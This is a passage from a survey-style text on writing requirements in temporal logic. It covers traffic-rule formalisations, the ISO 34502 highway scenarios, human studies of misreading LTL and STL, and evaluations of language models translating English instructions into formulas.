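The thresholds also affect the violation counts. Yu and colleagues allow a car to spend at most 6 seconds on the lane line during a lane change, because 99.92% of the lane changes in the data took no longer than that. Almost all drivers comply by construction, so the low violation rate is not evidence that they change lanes well.

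Maierhofer, Althoff and colleagues produced formulas for German interstate rules in 2020 and for intersections in 2022. According to Manas and colleagues, they worked with legal experts and used court decisions to define a "sufficient" distance. They also used the German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. Their experiments measured how many recorded vehicles obeyed the rules. Expert advice makes it less likely that a violation results from a misreading of the law in the formula, but a compliance rate alone cannot rule this out.

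### The ISO 34502 scenarios

ISO 34502 is an international standard for testing automated vehicles in critical situations. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for the standard's 24 highway scenarios, in which another vehicle cuts in, leaves the lane, approaches too fast from behind or drives too slowly ahead. The formulas define danger as a gap shorter than the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) distance.

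An early version of the formulas had parts of the form "the car keeps its lane until danger arises". An "until" formula is true immediately if its second part is already true, so most of the formulas were trivially true of recordings that began with the cars too close together. A later version fixed this by requiring a short period of safety at the start.

Reimann and colleagues tested seven of the formulas on highD, a collection of drone recordings of German highways. They found 99,656 pairs of cars that came dangerously close at some point. In 32,398 of these encounters, the cars had been safe for at least 0.6 seconds before the danger began. *Recall* is the share of these encounters that match at least one scenario formula.

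| Version of the formulas | Encounters matched | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The standard's wording, read strictly | 24,038 | 74.2% |
| Speeding up and slowing down also count | 30,288 | 93.5% |
| Looser conditions on the cars' positions as well | 31,139 | 96.1% |

The biggest improvement came from relaxing two terms, "acceleration" and "deceleration". In the standard, both refer to a difference in speed between the two cars. Under a strict reading, a decelerating car ahead must be slower from the start until danger arises, which excludes a car that is faster at first and then brakes sharply. The strict version missed some encounters as a result, and Reimann and colleagues conclude that the standard's wording needs clarification.

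Precision, the share of matches that are dangerous encounters, was guaranteed to be 100%, because every scenario formula includes the same definition of danger that the researchers used to select the encounters. Recall depends on that definition too. Without the requirement of a safe start, it falls to about 25%, mainly because many cars were already too close when they came into the drone's view. No person independently judged which encounters were dangerous, so the study cannot show whether the RSS distance matches human judgement.

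Other researchers had looked for cut-ins in the same recordings, so the differences between the counts come from the definitions. One study found 144 with one measure of danger and 7,219 with another. A second study used no measure of danger but set stricter conditions on the manoeuvre, and found 1,017. Reimann and colleagues' most inclusive definition gives 9,364, more than twice as many as their strict one, partly because it also counts cars that enter the lane *behind* the other vehicle, which few drivers would call a cut-in.

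### Does formalising lose the meaning?

Critics of formal specification argue that a formula discards context that nobody can recover from it. A driving examiner can judge whether a learner took reasonable care by considering everything that happened and what other people expect. Sogokon and colleagues note that some requirements cannot currently be formalised, such as aviation rules that refer to what a pilot of a certain skill could do. Manas and colleagues, who are sympathetic to formal methods, conclude that hard-coded traffic rules are often insufficient for real ambiguities and exceptions.

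Defenders reply that much of this context was never clear, and that writing a formula exposes the gaps. Esterle and colleagues found the conflict over merging because they had to write both rules precisely. Reimann and colleagues discovered how restrictive the standard's "acceleration" and "deceleration" are when they ran their formulas on recorded traffic. While writing the formulas, they also used a program that generates example trajectories for a formula. If an example satisfies the formula but is plainly not what they meant, the formula needs work, and there is no comparable test for a requirement written in prose.

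The defenders' evidence is stronger for the people who write the formulas than for those who use them. Yu and colleagues had to confront the vagueness of "not hinder", but a user of their monitor sees only that a car violated the lane-change rule, not the 14 m threshold or the congested traffic it was based on. Users can recover this context only if the authors publish the legal text, the thresholds and the reasons for them along with the formula, and if someone reads this material when a verdict is disputed.

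The law can also be left in prose. Manas and colleagues describe a system by Cai and colleagues that retrieves the relevant traffic laws and has a language model interpret them for the current situation. It can use context that a fixed formula omits and explain its decision in words. However, a language model may invent rules, misread exceptions or reach inconsistent conclusions, and formal verification cannot yet rule this out. A formula is the better choice for a speed limit or a minimum distance. Formulas can also detect particular failures of "reasonable care", such as a gap of 0.4 seconds at 70 km/h, but a driver who avoids all of them may still have been careless.

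## How well people and language models write and read formulas

Some formulas misstate a requirement because the people who wrote them misunderstood the logic. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022) describes the incident that led to the study. A roboticist introducing LTL at a research colloquium made a mistake that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed.

### Translating between English and LTL

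Their study at Brown University had four rounds over two years:

| Round | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 students | write translation questions and answer other students' questions |
| 2 | 57 students | 19 questions about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light |
| 3 | 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL | 9 questions each from round 2 |
| 4 | 11 students | 19 questions about a robotic locomotive, thinking aloud |

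The first round produced a list of suspected misconceptions, which the later rounds tested. People made about twice as many errors when writing formulas as when reading them:

| Wrong answers | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| LTL to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

The 28% figure comes from only 58 answers, two per person. The error rates for reading may be too low, because a participant can translate red U green as "red is on until green is on" without knowing what U requires. Greenman and colleagues therefore also showed participants a formula with a trajectory and asked whether the trajectory satisfied the formula.

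Each of the trajectories below exposes a mistaken belief that they found:

| Formula | Mistaken belief | Trajectory | Formula is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬(red ∧ X red ∧ XX red) | red is never on three times in a row | off, red, red, red, then off forever | true |
| red U green | green need never come on | red forever | false |
| red U green | red must go off when green comes on | red, then red and green forever | true |
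| F (red ∧ XG ¬red) | red is on in exactly one state | red, off, red, then off forever | true |

The first row shows the most common error in writing formulas, a missing "always". Without a G in front, the formula restricts only s0, s1 and s2. Every English-to-LTL question got at least one answer with a missing G. In a robot's specification, the same mistake would turn "never collide" into ¬collision, which only requires that the robot not be in a collision at the start. Readers make the opposite mistake and add an "always" that isn't there. Several read red → XXX red as a rule for every state, though it applies only at the first.

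The error in the second row is reading U as the weak until, W. On the trajectory questions, it accounted for 29 answers in round 2, which had 57 students, and 9 in round 4, which had 11. Two of the researchers' answers also contained it. An engineer who makes this error could write slow U clear for a robot in a doorway without realising that the robot violates the formula if the way never clears.

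The last row caught two formal-methods researchers and 15 students. They apparently read F as "the first time that red is on", but F can refer to any later state. A correct formula is ¬red U (red ∧ XG ¬red). With quantifiers over states, one can write the requirement more directly:

∃i: red(i) ∧ ∀j (red(j) → j = i)

Greenman and colleagues suggest that specification languages could let authors label a state and refer back to it, as the variable i lets them do here. Their study gives a reason to try this but doesn't test whether it would reduce errors.

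The students all took the same course with the same teacher, and nobody had a program to check the meaning of their formulas. Some errors came from ambiguity in the English. "Blue will turn on" can mean that blue is on now or later, or that it must first be off, and 18 answers in round 2 were correct for a reading the researchers had not intended. A correct answer can also hide a misconception. The formula (red U green) ∧ F green is equivalent to red U green, so someone who adds F green probably doesn't know that U already requires it.

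### Judging what a specification guarantees

An engineer who approves a specification has to consider every trajectory that satisfies it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this skill at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with 62 adults, most of whom had little or no training in formal methods. Each participant saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, along with a specification in signal temporal logic for the blue team's plans. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who never moved. There were three possible answers:

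- Every plan that satisfies the specification wins.
- No plan satisfies the specification.
- Some plan satisfies the specification but loses.

The participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%, but half the specifications were valid, so always choosing the first answer would have given about 50%.

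Participants were too ready to accept specifications. They accepted valid ones more often than they rejected them, but they did the same with specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for only one winning plan. If so, they answered a "for some" question when the task was a "for every" question. In a safety review, this mistake lets dangerous specifications through.

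The participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The 13 who described themselves as familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but their confidence didn't differ detectably between right and wrong answers.

Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Most preferred the text, but the format had no detectable effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols don't seem to have been the main obstacle.

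The 45% figure comes from a game, so it doesn't estimate how well engineers check real robots. Participants also had to apply game rules they had just learned, and many had only a short introduction to the notation. They earned 67 cents per correct answer and lost nothing for accepting a bad specification. A program could also check all the plans on a fixed grid. Still, the result counts against the common claim that people can easily interpret formal specifications. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims, and none had tested the claims on anyone other than their authors.

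The researchers recommend three changes to how people review specifications, none of which the experiment tested. Reviewers could choose the valid specification from several, so that they don't simply accept the one they are shown. Software could show example runs next to each formula. Training could teach reviewers to look for cases that break a rule, as auditors learn to do.

### Are first-order formulas harder to read?

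Neither human study answers this question. Greenman and colleagues used propositional LTL, and signal temporal logic has no variables for objects.

Z, a specification language built on set theory and first-order logic, is closer to quantified formulas than LTL is. According to Siu and colleagues, Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in Z often relied on everyday habits of reasoning when they should have followed the logic. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training. In a test by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, students in a specification course interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time, implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%. These scores can't be compared with those for LTL because the tasks and participants differed.

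A fair comparison would show people one requirement as either ∀t G (collected(t) → F returned(t)) or its expansion into separate rules for 20 trays, and have them judge the same trajectories. The quantified version is much shorter, which should help, but readers also have to work out the order of the quantifiers, which they don't have to do with a list of 20 rules.

### Temporal structure and predicates in automatic translation

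Language models can write formulas from English instructions. The translation has two parts that can fail separately, as an example from English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *GinSign*, shows. The instruction is "The robot must find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping":

1. **Temporal structure:** F (p₁ ∧ F p₂), where p₁ and p₂ stand for the two actions.
2. **Grounding:** p₁ is search(backpack) and p₂ is deliver(backpack, loading_dock), because those are the names in the robot's software.

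If the program links "bookbag" to the wrong item, the temporal structure is still right but the robot delivers the wrong thing.

English and colleagues tested their system, GinSign, on VLTL-Bench, a benchmark that pairs each requirement in English with a formula in the vocabulary of a particular system. The benchmark's three settings each have 4 to 7 predicates and 44 to 175 names for places and things. Each cell below gives the percentage of formulas with the right temporal structure, then the percentage that also had the right predicates and names.

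| Setting | NL2LTL, with GPT-4.1 | NL2TL | Lang2LTL | GinSign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 43.6, 38.4 | 98.7, 60.1 | 100, 73.6 | 100, 98.3 |
| Search and rescue | 41.8, 35.4 | 95.0, 54.4 | 100, 59.0 | 100, 93.4 |
| Warehouse | 42.6, 26.2 | 99.0, 46.2 | 100, 38.8 | 100, 95.0 |

Lang2LTL got the structure right every time, but more than 60% of its warehouse formulas were wrong. The warehouse is difficult because people often refer to items by words that don't resemble the items' names in the software.

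GinSign reduces the number of choices at each step. A small language model first picks a predicate from the system's list. The predicate determines the number and types of its arguments, so the model then chooses each argument from a shorter list. For deliver(backpack, loading_dock), the list for the first argument contains no places.

GinSign's high scores are for settings that were in its training data. When English and colleagues trained the model on two settings and tested it on the third, its F1 scores ranged from 51% to 87% for predicates and from 61% to 68% for arguments. A company with its own vocabulary will probably need training examples that use it.

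GinSign also produces only propositional LTL. Its output contains arguments, as in search(backpack), but no variables, so "Deliver every package" would have to become a list of named packages. English and colleagues leave quantifiers to future work.

Kamath and colleagues tested translation into the first-order language that their enforcement system, Agent-C, uses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules from the English policy for the retail tasks, and a small model, Qwen3-8B, then acted as the agent. It conformed to the policy in 100% of its runs and completed 42.11% of the tasks. Both figures were the same with hand-written rules.

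The generated rules differed from the hand-written ones and tended to include extra checks. In the test, these differences didn't matter on ordinary retail tasks with one agent. The test didn't include the adversarial tasks, where a missing condition would be more likely to have an effect.

### Household safety rules

*SENTINEL* tests whether language models can translate household safety rules into LTL. Experts wrote general rules, such as "a dangerous appliance that is on must eventually be turned off". A program then filled in the objects in each scene, such as the stove and the washing machine, which amounts to expanding an object quantifier. Annotators added English wording. The models received this wording and a description of the available objects and actions, and had to produce the formula.

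A program scores each answer by searching for a trajectory that satisfies either the answer or the reference formula, but not both. If there is none, the two formulas are equivalent. The table gives the percentage of answers that are equivalent to the reference. The breakdown by rule type covers only the older models.

| Model | All rules | Prohibitions | Ordering rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4 | – | – |
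| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 51.4 | 36.7 | 99.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1 | 74.4 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 50.2 | 95.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5 | 78.9 | 94.9 |

The models did worse on prohibitions, such as "do not put liquid next to electronics", than on rules about the order of events, although a prohibition usually needs only one temporal operator. *SENTINEL* attributes most of the difficulty to conditional prohibitions, which apply only in some states, such as when the stove is on. That may not fully explain the gap, because ordering rules have conditions as well, and GPT-5 translated almost all of them correctly.

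The wording of the rules may also be responsible. One of them tells the robot not to place a fire source next to something flammable while the fire source is on. For a candle and paper, the reference formula is:

G (lit ∧ beside → false), or equivalently G (lit → ¬beside)

The sentence, however, is about *placing* the candle. A more literal formula is G (lit ∧ ¬beside → X ¬beside), which forbids moving a lit candle next to paper but not lighting a candle that is already there. The reference formula is safer, but a model that produced the literal one would have received no credit for a reasonable translation.

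*SENTINEL* also tested whether models plan more safely when they see the rules as formulas. The figures are the percentages of plans without a safety violation:

| Model | No rules given | Rules in English | Rules in LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 73.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.2 | 90.6 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.5 | 84.3 | 86.5 |

Most of the benefit comes from giving the model the rules in any form. Writing them in LTL adds at most 2.2 percentage points, so the main advantage of a formula for these models is that a program can check the plan against it.

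### Agreement with the reference or with the speaker

Checking a translation for equivalence to a reference formula is an exact test, but it measures agreement with whoever wrote the reference. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found 114 instructions that appear more than once in their benchmarks with conflicting reference formulas. A translator that always gives the same formula for such an instruction will be marked wrong at least once.

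Their results also suggest that knowing a benchmark's conventions improves a model's score. GPT-5.2, given 20 examples, produced a wrong formula about 48% of the time. T5, a much smaller and older model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task, was wrong only about 2% of the time. T5 is unlikely to understand English better than GPT-5.2. It has probably learned the benchmark's conventions for writing formulas, which is useful only to people who follow the same conventions.

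Some sentences have more than one correct formula. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, discuss "Every agent can prevent a breach":

- For every agent there is some breach that it can prevent, perhaps a different one for each agent: ∀x ∃y prevents(x, y), where x ranges over agents and y over breaches.
- There is one breach that every agent can prevent: ∃y ∀x prevents(x, y).

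If one guard can stop an intruder only at the front door and another only at the back, the first formula is true and the second is false. Aruta and colleagues' dataset of 1,100 sentences about what agents can guarantee lists both formulas when both readings are reasonable. Listing both is fairer to the translator, but a robot can follow only one, and we can't tell from the dataset which reading a particular speaker intended.

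The best small fine-tuned model was right 84% of the time, and the best commercial model, given a few examples, was right 86% of the time. A language model did the scoring, so the choice of judge affected the results. Llama-3.3-70B agreed most closely with human experts. The strongest commercial models were the least reliable judges because they rejected too many acceptable formulas that were written differently from the reference.

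Even a single, unambiguous reference formula may not capture what the speaker meant. For example, a manager might tell a robot to "stay away from the loading bay" but mean only while trucks are unloading. An annotator who writes G ¬loading-bay has translated the words correctly, and a model that produces the same formula is scored as correct. But a robot that follows this formula can never enter the bay to collect deliveries.

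### Rejecting doubtful translations

A translator that recognises its doubtful outputs can pass them to a person. Wang and colleagues' method estimates how suspicious a formula is in two ways:

- **Back-translation:** GPT-5.2 translates the formula back into English, and GPT-5.4 compares the result with the original instruction.
- **Repetition:** The translator processes the same instruction five times, and a program counts how many of the formulas are equivalent.

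The overall score is the average of the two. One can measure its quality by the probability that a wrong formula gets a higher suspicion score than a correct one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. SpaTiaL is a logic for spatial relations between objects.

| Score | Signal temporal logic | SpaTiaL |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | 0.634 | 0.871 |
| Repetition | 0.655 | 0.867 |
| Average of both | 0.706 | 0.920 |

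Repeated translation and back-translation catch different errors. Repetition shows where the translator is inconsistent, but it misses mistakes that recur in every attempt. In signal temporal logic, 37.5% of the formulas that came out the same in all five attempts were wrong, and back-translation detected some of these errors.

The method then needs a threshold above which it rejects a formula. Suppose the user accepts a risk of 10% and has 200 test instructions with known answers. The method chooses the highest threshold for which

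(wrong formulas accepted + 1) / (200 + 1) ≤ 0.10.

This allows at most 19 wrong formulas among those accepted. The extra 1 in the numerator accounts for the next translation possibly being wrong. If new instructions resemble the test instructions, the probability that a translation is both wrong and accepted is then at most 10% on average.

This limit counts rejected translations as harmless, so the error rate among accepted formulas can be higher than the limit. In signal temporal logic, the method accepted only 34.7% of translations at the 10% setting. If 10% of all translations were wrong but accepted, about 29% of the accepted formulas (0.10/0.347) would be wrong. With SpaTiaL, where the translator was better, the method accepted 88.9%, and the same calculation gives about 11%. For LTL, it rejected every translation. A user who wants nine out of ten *accepted* formulas to be correct needs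 a different limit.

### Patterns and controlled English

A catalogue of tested formulas can save people from writing common requirements from scratch. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) illustrates why this is useful with the instruction "visit the kitchen and the office", which may or may not mean that the robot should visit the kitchen first. If it does, an expert might write F (kitchen ∧ F office). But this formula also accepts a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again. The correct version adds the requirement ¬office U kitchen.

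Menghi and colleagues collected 245 requirements from robotics papers and derived 22 patterns from them, including visiting places in order and patrolling. Their tool, PsALM, lets users combine patterns in structured English and produces the formula in LTL or CTL. The patterns could express 1,154 of 1,251 existing specifications, or 92%. Menghi and colleagues also checked the patterns in simulated buildings and on two real robots.

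This is good evidence that the catalogue covers most robot missions and that its formulas are correct. The coverage figure doesn't measure whether users choose the right pattern. A user who picks "visit" but means "visit in order" will get a correct formula for "visit", which doesn't specify an order.

English keywords can also mislead. In the language that Brown students used in round 2, the operator X was called "after". Some students wrote "red after (not red)", as in English, to say that one thing comes after another. The software accepted the formula but applied "after" only to what followed and silently inserted an "and" before it. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator "next_state" for round 4, and their data suggest that this helped. The developers of Alloy, the modelling tool behind the language, agreed to change the insertion rule, so such a formula now causes an error.

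The evidence for English-like notation is therefore mixed. People prefer it, but in Siu and colleagues' experiment it did not make them more accurate.

### Examples, back-translations and questions

Showing people trajectories looks more promising. In round 2 of the Brown study, Greenman and colleagues found signs of a misconception in about 12% of answers (64 of 513) on whether a trajectory satisfied a formula. This is far below the error rates for translation, but the formulas were different and a yes-or-no question is easier to get right by guessing.

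Several participants described the formula G (red → (X ¬red ∧ XX red)) as "red blinks forever", but a light that is never on also satisfies it, vacuously. Showing them that example would expose the error, while a blinking light, which also satisfies the formula, would only confirm their belief. Greenman and colleagues suggest that asking people for one satisfying and one violating trajectory might have prevented such mistakes.

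When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the Brown data, they found that second-round students had more trouble recognising trajectories that violated a formula than ones that satisfied it. A program that shows examples to reviewers should therefore mark which ones violate the formula and where.

Language models benefit from such feedback too. In *SENTINEL*, Claude Opus 4.7 revised its household plans up to three times. The share of safe runs rose by 10.8 percentage points when a formula checker showed it the violations, and by 5.2 points when another copy of the model acted as the judge. The judge recognised 95% of the safe runs but missed or misidentified the problem in nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, a bias towards acceptance similar to that of the human participants.

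Translating a formula back into English helps people who can't read the notation, but the English may be as ambiguous as the original instruction. If a program translates red U green as "red is on until green is on", a reader who thinks green need never come on won't notice that the formula requires it. "Green must come on at some point, and red stays on until then" would make that requirement clear. Used alone as an automatic test on signal temporal logic, back-translation scored a modest 0.634.

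A program can also ask the user what an instruction means. *VernaCopter* (van de Laar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone planner in which GPT-4o translates a conversation into signal temporal logic. The model can ask for missing details before it writes the formula. Another program then computes a path, which the user sees in a simulator and can accept or reject without having to read the formula.

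Van de Laar and colleagues report that this planner was more reliable than one in which the language model produced the path directly. But in their obstacle-avoidance test, both planners received the single command "Reach the goal while avoiding all obstacles", so the result provides little evidence about whether clarifying questions help.

Approving a path is a sensible check for one flight, because the drone will fly the path the user has seen. It is weaker evidence that the formula matches what the user wants, because in another building the planner may satisfy the same formula with a path the user would have rejected.
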